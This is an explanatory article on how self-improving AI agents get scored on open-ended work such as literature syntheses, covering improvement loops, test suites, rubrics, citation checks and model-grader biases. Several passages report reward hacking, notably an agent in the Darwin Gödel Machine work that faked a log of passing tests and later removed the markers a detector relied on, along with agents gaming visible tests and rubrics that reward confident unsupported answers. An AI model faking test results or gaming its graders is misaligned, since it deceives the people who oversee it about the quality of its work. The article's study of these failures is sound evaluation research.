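# Outcome signals for self-improving agents on tasks without automated tests

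## Self-improving agents and what replaces a test suite

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. A self-improving agent runs in a loop. Each round changes its prompts, tools, memory or model weights, then keeps or discards the change based on a score. The idea predates language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that EURISKO's success depended heavily on the user, who read the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Programmers can now do much of that checking with a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Most research and writing tasks have no test suite, so the loop has to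 get its score from a substitute.

An agent that writes literature syntheses might be asked whether smaller school classes improve reading. It finds the relevant studies, reads them and returns several pages, with citations, on what the evidence supports. Its developer wants it to get better from month to month without having to check every page, and so has to decide what counts as better and how to measure that automatically.

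### The improvement loop

One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The version now in use, called the incumbent, works through a batch of tasks. The synthesis agent might answer forty questions.
2. A grader of some kind scores each finished piece.
3. The agent, or a second model, reads the weak reports and the logs behind them and looks for a cause. Perhaps the agent read only abstracts.
4. It writes a change meant to remove that cause, such as an instruction to open the full text of any study the report relies on. The changed agent is the candidate.
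5. The candidate does a batch of tasks too, and a rule called a regression gate compares the two sets of scores and decides which version carries on.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" to mean the machinery that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. They also distinguish improving an output from improving the agent. An agent that rewrites a report before handing it over has improved itself only if something carries over to later tasks.

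That line matters because a wrong score does more damage past it. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the same model-based verifier affects both the current answer and the agent's memory. The verifier scores a draft, identifies the weakest criterion and prompts a single local repair. The user gets the repaired version only if it outscores the draft by a set margin. Only an accepted repair can add a lesson to the agent's memory, so one bad judgement can spoil the current answer and also mislead the agent on later tasks.

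Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is everything around the model: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The loop can change either. Changing the weights means training, for instance on the highest-scoring syntheses. Training is slow and expensive, and it alters the model's behaviour everywhere. Prompts and tools are text and code, so a developer can easily add or remove a search instruction or a script that extracts sample sizes. Memory holds notes from earlier tasks, for example that a certain journal's abstracts tend to overstate the results. It can grow with every task, which probably makes it the easiest place for a bad lesson to enter unnoticed.

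All three kinds of change depend on the same measurement. An *outcome signal* is any measurement of finished work that the loop uses to decide whether the agent got better. *Target quality* is what the people who want the work actually care about; for a synthesis, that is roughly whether a reader who relies on it comes away with a correct picture of the evidence. Nobody can measure that cheaply, so the loop uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. Ren and colleagues define an agent's capability after round t as

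m_t = E[Φ(x, τ)],

the average score that an evaluator Φ gives to the agent's runs τ on tasks x kept out of the improvement process. In coding, Φ can be a program that runs tests. Elsewhere it is usually a language model with a list of criteria, and sometimes a panel of people. The formula is the same in each case, but the meaning of m_t depends entirely on Φ.

### What a test suite provides

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so in the best-known coding case, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark. They began with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, an agent from a growing archive read the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature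 and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent first attempted 10 tasks, to check that it could still edit code, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, the most promising agents went on to 200. The archive also kept mediocre agents, because some turned out to be ancestors of good ones.

After 80 iterations the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model stayed the same, and the gains came from changes such as finer-grained file editing and making several attempts before choosing one. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and used tests for grading.

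The loop could run because those tests check each patch automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of tests for each issue. One group fails before the fix and must pass after it. The other passes before the fix and must still pass afterwards, which catches a fix that breaks something else. A patch solves the issue only if it passes both groups.

A test suite gives the loop a fixed standard, since the hundredth candidate faces the same tests as the first. The results are repeatable, apart from the occasional "flaky" test that passes on one run and fails on the next. Tests also usually take little enough compute that a loop can collect thousands of results. The results don't depend on how persuasive the output is, so a confident comment above a broken function doesn't affect whether the function passes.

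That last property is probably the hardest to replace, because a language model grading a report reads the same fluent prose that might mislead a human. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tracks a judge's false-pass rate as a sign of how far the judge has drifted towards rewarding form over outcome.

Tests are imperfect too. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, because they were badly written, broke other code or did not fix the problem. METR adjusted this estimate for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches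 that the projects had merged years before. The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to review, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what the agents could have done with feedback.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that when OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. The audit covered only the 27.6% of the benchmark where models struggled, so the rate for the whole set is presumably lower. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some have tests that check for details the instructions never mention, and others have tests that cover too little to catch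 an incomplete fix.

Agents can also game tests. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents visible tests that check features one at a time, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features. Every frontier agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that never ran its unit tests but faked a log showing that they had passed. When the researchers then rewarded the system for not faking tool use, it sometimes removed the markers that their detector relied on and got a perfect score.

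A test suite is also a proxy, but an unusually good one, because engineers can read a bad test, agree on what is wrong with it and fix it. It is much harder to do that with a grader's opinion of a ten-page synthesis.

### Why open-ended work has no equivalent

A question about class sizes has many good answers. Two excellent syntheses might organise the evidence differently, cite different studies and have almost no sentences in common. A developer can store one of them as a reference answer, but similarity to that reference is a poor measure of quality.

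Quality also has several dimensions, which can conflict. A synthesis can be accurate but leave out half the literature, or cover everything and be unreadable. Any single score has to weigh these dimensions against each other, and the people who want the work may disagree about the weights. A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, makes the weights explicit but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

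Some errors are not apparent from the output alone. In an office example from *Reward Engine* (2026), a weekly report puts a completion rate at 92%, but the rows of the source spreadsheet give 78%. The report passes a check that the file exists, and it can pass a model grader that judges it as a whole. Anyone who opens the spreadsheet can catch this error. In a literature synthesis, the equivalent might be a trial whose control group also received the treatment, which only a reader who knows the field would catch.

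Finally, a bad synthesis may do its harm a year later, when someone has built a study or a policy on it, whereas a bad patch can fail within minutes. By then it is hard to tell which paragraph was to blame. Ren and colleagues similarly contrast software with science, where feedback is often slow, costly and only partly automated. They add that scientific agents cannot easily verify novelty or correctness on their own, so an agent that appears to improve may just be exploiting a weak proxy.

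Better checking can still produce modest gains. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an evaluator that opens the finished files and inspects the state of the system with tools. Without any outside feedback, the method beat the strongest comparable methods by 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points on three sets of workplace tasks. When the researchers held the pool of outputs fixed and improved only the checking, the agent recovered successful outputs that were already in the pool. Xu and colleagues also report gains on six open-ended benchmarks. With the smaller of their two models, a final evaluator preferred the system's answers to the same model's unaided answers 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The system never saw this evaluator's verdicts.

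### Four assumptions behind any proxy

Whatever stands in for the test suite, a loop that trusts it is assuming four things.

The proxy has to rank outputs the way target quality ranks them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the ordering given by the true objective. Ordering is enough, because the gate only makes comparisons: a grader that marks every synthesis ten points too high does no harm. A result from Xu and colleagues puts a size on what good ranking is worth. Suppose the loop chooses between two drafts, that exactly one of them is adequate in a fraction q of cases, and that the grader picks the adequate one with probability p in those cases. Compared with tossing a coin, the share of adequate outputs rises by

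q × (p − ½).

Suppose exactly one of two drafts is good on 20% of tasks, and the grader picks the good one 70% of the time in those cases. Using the grader then raises the success rate by 4 percentage points over choosing at random. If the grader picks the good draft less than half the time, the loop would do better choosing at random. If the two drafts are always equally good or equally bad, no grader can help.

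The proxy's errors also must not all lean one way. Random errors average out over enough tasks. If a grader's score for a single report is typically off by 10 points at random, the average over 100 reports is typically off by only 1. But if the grader gives longer reports 3 extra points, averaging over more reports doesn't remove the bonus, and a candidate that has only learned to write longer reports can beat a better incumbent. Averaging doesn't correct for blind spots either. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a signal with a limited number of dimensions must put too little effort into whatever the signal leaves out. For example, the synthesis agent has no reason to check for retracted papers if the score doesn't reward it.

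The agreement also has to survive optimisation, and here the trouble has a name. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A proxy may track quality well across the work an agent normally produces and still fail on the unusual work that scores highest, which is exactly what a loop goes looking for. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a neat numerical example with three possible outputs. The score is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature:

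| Output | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If the agent produces A 50% of the time, B 45% and C 5%, average quality is 0.74. Score and quality are positively correlated, so a developer who checked the grader against a sample of ordinary output would find it useful. But an optimiser that fully maximises the score will produce C every time, and quality will fall to 0.4.

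How strongly the loop optimizes its proxy therefore matters. In the formal model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), optimizing an imperfect proxy improves on the starting point if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but ends in disaster if the agent is sufficiently capable. In real training runs, too, scores have risen while quality has not. Ren and colleagues recommend evaluating the final results with a separate judge that was not used for the updates. This judge can reveal that the training judge has stopped tracking quality, provided the two do not share the same weaknesses.

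Last, the tasks in the loop have to resemble the work the agent will do later. This is a problem for test suites too. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. Its best Polyglot agent improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which describes a successor system, also found that a higher coding score doesn't always mean an agent is better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that it did.

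In open-ended work, someone has to invent the practice tasks, and the easiest source is the agent itself. *OpenSkill* (2026), whose agent builds its own practice tasks, acknowledges that tasks that are too easy can overstate how good the agent's new skills are. For example, a synthesis agent may score very well on practice questions that dozens of published reviews cover, but do worse on a user's question that has only four small studies behind it, two of which disagree.

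## Breaking a report into claims, citations and rubric criteria

It is hard to judge consistently whether a report is good. Two readers of a synthesis on class sizes may care about different things, and a model grader may focus on different things from one run to the next. Evaluators therefore ask many smaller questions instead, such as whether a link opens, whether the cited trial supports a particular sentence, and whether the report gives the size of the effect on reading. They can check some of these with plain code and use a language model for the rest. They then use a formula to combine the answers into the single number that the improvement loop needs.

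### Checks that plain code can do

A link checker requests each cited page and records the server's response. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 53,090 links that ten models and research agents had produced for one set of research questions. Depending on the model, 5–18% of the links did not resolve. The researchers then looked up the failed links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links had no archived copy and probably never existed. The other failed links were to real pages that had gone offline. The two faults need different fixes. A dead page suggests that the search index is out of date, and an invented address suggests that the model is not copying links from pages it found.

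A link checker that counts 403 errors as broken links would penalise the synthesis agent for citing journals, because many academic publishers block automated visitors and return that code. On a second set of questions, links returning this error made up 6.6–17.0% of all links, depending on the model. Rao and colleagues left them out of the failure count, and an audit with a real browser found that 99.7% of the blocked pages were live. When the researchers gave three models a link checker as a tool, the share of broken links in their answers fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged.

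Quotations are also easy to check, because you only need to see whether the words appear in the source. In practice, the match has to allow for differences in capitals, punctuation and ellipses. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks how novel a paper is, uses a similarity ratio of 2M/T, where M is the number of matching tokens (roughly, words) and T is the total number in both texts. A 20-word quotation that shares 18 words with a 20-word passage scores 36/40, or 0.9. If the system cannot find the quotation behind a verdict that earlier work refutes a paper's novelty, it downgrades the verdict to "cannot refute".

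Code can catch citation errors that a strong model misses. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on legal citations that had been changed to point to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 caught only 55.5% of the changes. Most of these examples included a quotation, and in 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page, so a simple text search would have caught the error.

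A script can also confirm that a report has a methods section and a reference list, or count its words. These checks measure little of a report's quality, so they usually carry little weight. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets, assigns 0.08% of the total score to the correct file extension and 10.36% to the accuracy of the final calculation. A rubric can also make a basic requirement a condition for earning any points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole score to zero if a response gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages.

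A word limit stops the loop from raising the score by writing ever longer reports. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ResearchRubrics* that longer reports tended to score higher for two of the three research agents they tested, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. They think most of this reflects real information, but their data can't rule out a grader that favours length.

Code can't determine whether a genuine quotation supports the claim it is attached to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models 222 clinical questions and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a model grader found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them and partially supported most of the others. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better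 quotations, the supported share rose to 85.1%, so the claims were mostly sound and the model had quoted too little.

### Citation and coverage measures

A person or model must judge whether the cited sources support each claim, and we then need a way to count the verdicts. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real computer science questions that call for long answers, uses four measures. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) defines them as below, and the example counts are for an imaginary report on class sizes.

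| Measure | Definition | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | Share of citations that fully or partly support the claim they are attached to | 24 of 30 | 0.80 |
| Citation recall | Share of claims that their citations fully support | 14 of 20 | 0.70 |
| Answer recall | Share of the necessary points that the report covers | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Answer relevance | Share of paragraphs that directly address the question | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |

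The benchmark averages the four scores, which gives 0.75 here. The full calculation averages citation precision claim by claim and gives half credit when only a source's title is available. *AstaBench* (2025), the wider suite that includes ScholarQA-CS2, marks each necessary point 0, 1 or 2 and counts critical points double.

Precision and recall should be measured together because either is easy to raise alone. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) gives the extreme case of a response that cites every page on the internet for every statement, which would have high citation recall but very low precision. Answer recall and answer relevance should be paired for a similar reason, since a report that rambles through every related topic will probably cover most of the necessary points. Real agents also trade citation count against accuracy differently. Sharma and colleagues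 report that Gemini's research agent produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy, or about 90 good and 21 bad, while Perplexity's produced 31 with 90% accuracy, or about 28 good and 3 bad.

A grader has to find the claims in a report before it can count the supported ones, and writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert reports, gives the example of a cited sentence about record solar cell efficiencies followed by an uncited one that explains the increase. Its system works out which earlier sentences the uncited one depends on and checks the claim against the sources they cite. With the settings chosen for the benchmark, the system found about 91% of the claims that human annotators had marked. It was less reliable at deciding which claims were checkable, and errors in that step change the denominator of every citation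 measure. Its F1 score there, which combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct, was 79%.

All four measures can also miss a biased selection of evidence. A synthesis that accurately cites three favourable trials and ignores five unfavourable ones could get full marks for its citations. Answer recall would catch the omission only if the list of necessary points included the unfavourable trials.

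### The weighted rubric

A rubric extends that list to anything a grader can mark as met or not met, and it can use negative weights for faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

Here is a small rubric for the class-size question, with weights of 5, 3, 2 and −4:

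| Criterion | Weight | First draft | Draft with an extra paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the size of the effect on reading in randomised trials | 5 | met: 5 | met: 5 |
| Explains why the studies disagree | 3 | not met: 0 | met: 3 |
| States which ages the studies covered | 2 | met: 2 | met: 2 |
| Presents a mere correlation as cause and effect | −4 | committed: 0 | committed: 0 |
| **Score** | | **7/14 = 0.50** | **10/14 = 0.71** |

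The extra paragraph raises the score by 0.21 without correcting the fault. Correcting the fault instead would have given a score of 11/14, or 0.79. But correcting it might require rereading the studies and rewriting the conclusion, and the loop will accept any change that raises the score.

Sharma and colleagues instead subtract the weights of any faults committed and divide by the positive weights alone, so the two drafts score 3/10 and 6/10. For any one rubric, the two formulas rank reports in the same order, because one is a linear rescaling of the other. The rankings can differ once a developer averages scores over many tasks, since some rubrics put more weight on faults than others. An empty page scores 0 under the second formula but 4/14, or 0.29, under the first, because it avoids the fault.

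The first formula does have the advantage that a criterion worded as "commits the fault", with a weight of −4, has exactly the same effect as one worded as "avoids the fault", with a weight of 4. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for legal and financial reasoning, adjusts its scores by the lowest possible score partly so that this choice of wording matters less.

Under either formula, a report can make up for a serious failure with easy successes. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example with equally weighted criteria, in which a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores a correct one by including a heading and a friendly closing line. Overlapping criteria cause a related problem, because a single good recommendation can earn credit three times. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests testing a rubric by finding the highest score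 a report can get while failing just one core criterion. In the class-size rubric, a report that fails only the first criterion never gives the size of the effect, but it still scores 9/14, or 0.64, which is higher than the first draft's score.

Several papers offer fixes for how rubric criteria combine into a score. *MBABench-2.0* fixes the weight of each category in advance, so a category with twenty small checks counts for no more of the total than it would with two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes grouping criteria so that a report earns credit only if it meets the whole group. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* goes further and gives a response a score of zero if it fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them.

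Sharma and colleagues reserve weights of −4 and −5 for errors that make a report harmful or invalidate its reasoning. If the developer made such errors disqualifying, both class-size drafts would score zero and the extra paragraph would not raise the score. But one grading mistake on an essential criterion can then give a good report a zero, so this rule probably makes sense only for criteria that the grader rarely gets wrong.

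### Who writes the criteria

Experts are the obvious choice for writing rubric criteria, but also the most expensive. For *ResearchRubrics*, one person drafted each task and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made final adjustments. The benchmark's 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per task. Its experts had strong technical backgrounds and worked in areas they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in each subject.

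Sharma and colleagues also tested how the wording of the criteria affects agreement between model graders and humans. Adding short examples raised agreement by about 3 percentage points, while having a model rewrite the criteria with extra detail lowered it by 15–20 points. They suspect that the rewriting shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

Models can write whole rubrics cheaply. ScholarQA-CS2 automatically generates its lists of necessary points from candidates in the answers of the systems it evaluates. This could favour the systems that supplied the points, though *AstaBench* reports that drawing on more systems helps reduce the bias. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 44,102 criteria for 144 research tasks from linked Wikipedia articles. Each criterion requires a report to cover a documented relationship between two topics.

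Claude Opus 4.8 wrote those tasks and criteria, and Claude Opus 5 came first on the benchmark. To check for favouritism, Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, build a second version, and compared four agents on ten cases. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to establish whether the original benchmark favoured Claude, but the smaller lead gives developers some reason not to let one model family both write the rubric and compete under it.

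Rubrics that models write for themselves are often much worse than human ones. On RubricBench, a grader uses a rubric to decide which of two answers people preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports about 59–60% accuracy with model-written rubrics and 83.1% with human-written ones. *RubricBench* (2026) found that extra computing time did not close the gap. A bad rubric can be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. Better methods help a great deal. The one introduced in *Support Vector Rubrics* reached 82.8%, close to the 83.1% for human rubrics, though human rubrics remained better on rare, high-stakes distinctions such as when to refuse a request.

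*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether model-written rubrics reward unsupported conclusions. Each of its 169 tasks demands a firm conclusion from documents that don't support one, so an honest answer has to point out the gap. For each task, one model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, a second writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible under that rubric, and a third grades that answer alongside an honest one. A checking model then compares the second model's answer with a list of permitted and prohibited claims that was hidden from the rubric writer. The rubric fails if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

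One task requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents contain no prevention trials. A criterion in Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant zero probability. A dishonest answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, explaining that the documents give no basis for a figure, scored 36.

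Across the 150 tasks that every model attempted, dishonest answers matched or beat honest ones on 8% of tasks with the best rubric writer, Claude Opus 5, and on 26% with the worst, GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks the researchers picked for being hard, this rate ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the lists of permitted claims failed on none of those 45, so good rubrics for these tasks exist. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate for all three models the researchers tried, but the best still failed on 22% of the hard tasks.

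The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics and answers fixed and changed only the checking model, the failure rate rose from 33.3% to 75.6% with one replacement and 66.7% with another. Claude Opus 5 also served as both the attacker and the checker in the main comparison. For the synthesis agent, the practical risk is that the loop will learn to supply a clear answer when the rubric requires one, even if no good studies address the question.

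Some cheaper quality checks use agreement between graders. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three models and three experienced financial analysts marked 4,052 items. The analysts agreed with one another on 83.4% of the items where the models all agreed, and were split on 60.2% of the items where the models were split. Disagreement between models is therefore a reasonable sign that a criterion is unclear. Rewriting criteria until models agree is riskier, because *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made graders agree more with each other but not with people.

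### How finely to divide and mark

Han and colleagues used *DEER* to test whether a hundred criteria help graders more than a few do. They asked experts to rate 45 reports and had five model graders score the same reports, adding one component to the graders' instructions at a time. The first component was a set of broad dimensions of quality, such as analytical soundness. The second was 101 detailed rubric items, the same for every task. The third was guidance that an expert had written for the particular task, listing what an adequate report on that question should contain.

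| Grader's instructions | Correlation with experts | Agreement with experts on the better of two reports | Consistency between graders (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| + dimensions | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| + detailed rubric items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| + expert guidance | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |

The detailed items slightly lowered agreement with experts, but the drop was smaller than the differences among the graders. The expert guidance raised correlation the most and made the graders more consistent. For comparison, the experts' ratings correlated with each other at 0.81, and they agreed on which report was better 79% of the time.

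Detailed criteria can still be useful. The guidance is itself a list of checkable statements, much like a rubric for one task. The 101 general items lacked subject-specific information. An item about whether a report covers the relevant evidence doesn't help a grader who has never heard of the main class-size trial. Because each step built on the last, these results don't show how well the guidance would work without the general items.

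*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that arranging criteria in a hierarchy helped models find criteria that a flat list missed. Showing graders the broader heading above each criterion also helped them spot violations.

The developer also has to choose how many verdicts to allow, such as two ("met" and "not met") or three (adding "partly met"). Huang and colleagues compared model graders with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 judgements from 12 reports. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages F1 across the possible verdicts so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

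| Grader | Two levels | Three levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 | 0.087 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 | 0.235 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 | 0.122 |

Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap of about 20 points. Some of the gap comes from how the verdicts were compared. In both studies, graders chose between three verdicts, and the researchers then counted "partly met" as "not met", which removes every disagreement between those two verdicts. The studies show that people and models disagree about what counts as "partly met", but they don't show that graders do better when asked a simpler question.

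Two levels still seem the safer default for a loop, since a middle verdict that graders apply inconsistently adds noise to every comparison. With only two levels, though, the loop gets no signal when a report goes from ignoring a topic to half covering it. Splitting a broad criterion into smaller ones recovers some of that information. It also removes a common source of error. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders often gave full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

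### What a sum of parts can miss

The main objection to scoring a report in parts is that a good report is more than a collection of good parts. A synthesis could meet every criterion in the class-size rubric with four unconnected sentences. It could explain on page two why the studies disagree, then ignore that explanation in its conclusion. It could give the best trial one sentence and a weak one three pages, and still meet a criterion that only requires the best trial to appear. Insight is even harder to score this way, because a rubric written in advance can't include a criterion for a point nobody expected.

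*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared rubrics that ask for one overall judgement with rubrics split into parts. On one essay question, splitting the rubric nearly always improved agreement with human raters. On two others, the overall rubric did better than most of the split versions. Splitting also lowered agreement on judging how well a response followed instructions. The paper suggests that splitting helps when the overall rubric is complicated, and that the method of combining the parts also matters. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rubric scores, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, but graders without the rubric preferred the original.

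A rubric can also include criteria about the argument itself. *ResearchRubrics* has criteria on synthesis, such as whether a report identifies trends across several studies and draws them together. Failures on synthesis and on unstated requirements made up 45–50% of all failures, so a rubric can detect weak arguments. But a grader has to understand most of the report to mark such a criterion, so much of the simplicity of small questions is lost.

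A second response is to keep the small questions but combine their answers differently. *DRBench Pro* arranges its criteria in a tree, where each main branch is a research direction and deeper criteria follow a chain of related facts. Its breadth score weights every main branch equally. Its depth score gives credit for following a chain, with less credit for later facts if the report skips the link that leads to them. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth, so a report that scores 0.8 on one and 0.2 on the other gets 0.4, compared with 0.5 under a simple average.

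Huang and colleagues compared this tree-based score with a plain count of criteria, using experts' ratings of 72 reports. The tree-based score had a rank correlation of 0.833 with the experts' overall ratings, compared with 0.597 for the plain count. Both scores used the same grader verdicts on the individual criteria. This is good evidence that combining the verdicts differently can recover much of what a simple sum loses, at least for proportion and coverage. However, the criteria only concern what a report covers, so a report that covers its topic well but argues badly could still score highly.

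The most direct response is to score the whole report as well. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a model grader give each report separate marks from 0 to 4 for comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity and insight, plus an overall mark that was not a sum of the others. They measured repetition separately by comparing pairs of paragraphs, because graders often missed it when reading the full report.

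The overall marks added information to the four separate marks. Averaging the separate marks would put Gemini's research agent second of the four agents tested, but its overall mark of 2.93 was the lowest. Its reports were also the longest and most repetitive, which may be why. An overall mark gives the loop little information about what to fix, whereas a failed criterion points to a specific fault. A developer can use the rubric to find possible changes and the overall mark to help check whether they improved the report.

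Overall marks are also imprecise. Across the quality marks, Fan and colleagues' grader differed from the average of three experts by 0.72 points per report, even after they had adjusted its instructions to match those experts on the same 120 reports. That difference is larger than the 0.61-point gap between the best and worst agents' overall marks. Averaging over 100 reports reduces the random part of the error, but it doesn't remove a consistent error in grading long reports.

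## How well model graders judge long documents

In an automatic loop, a language model usually reads the report, judges it on each criterion and gives the overall mark. Most of the evidence that such graders agree with people comes from short answers. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the outputs in seven existing tests of graders and found average lengths of 94 to 446 tokens. A research report is often twenty times as long. Its grader has to notice whether page nine contradicts page two, and whether a report with ten pages of background actually answers the question.

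### Scoring, comparing and ranking

A grader can score one report on a scale, pick the better of two, or put several in order.

Scoring requires the least grading, because the developer of the synthesis agent can grade the incumbent's forty reports once, store the marks and compare every later candidate's marks with them. But the grader scores each report on its own, so it may give 8 out of 10 to both a good report and a slightly better one.

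Comparing two reports puts small differences side by side, which suits a loop with one incumbent and one candidate. The cost grows quickly with more versions. Ten versions make 45 pairs, or 90 gradings per task if the grader sees each pair in both orders. Comparisons also produce only wins and losses, so researchers often convert them into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each version a strength, and the chance that version A beats version B depends only on the gap between their strengths a and b:

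P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal strengths give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

A grader that ranks a whole set of documents at once must fit them all in its prompt. In one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, a grader ranks four scientific surveys that average nearly 29,000 tokens each, or about 115,000 tokens in total. In parts of their study, the documents, rubric and reference material together exceeded a grader's input limit, and it gave no verdict.

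### Position, length, leniency and self-preference

When a model grader compares two documents, their order can change which one it chooses. Chen and colleagues swapped the order of paired pieces of creative writing and checked whether each grader still chose the same piece. Kimi-K2.6 changed its choice on 10.6% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62.0% and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7%. A grader that chose at random would change its choice on half the pairs, so only rates well above 50% clearly show a preference for one position. A grader that finds no clear difference between the pieces probably defaults to one position, either first or second.

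The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, then either average the two results or treat a contradiction as a tie. A grader can be much more accurate on the pairs where its two verdicts agree than it is overall. Averaged over both orders, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with people on 58% of the creative pairs, but it contradicted itself on 62% of them. Each contradictory pair counts as half right, so those pairs contributed 31 of the 58 percentage points. The other 27 points came from the remaining 38% of pairs, where its accuracy would be about 72% if it always named a winner. The same calculation gives only 57% for Kimi-K2.6, so a grader can be very consistent without being very accurate.

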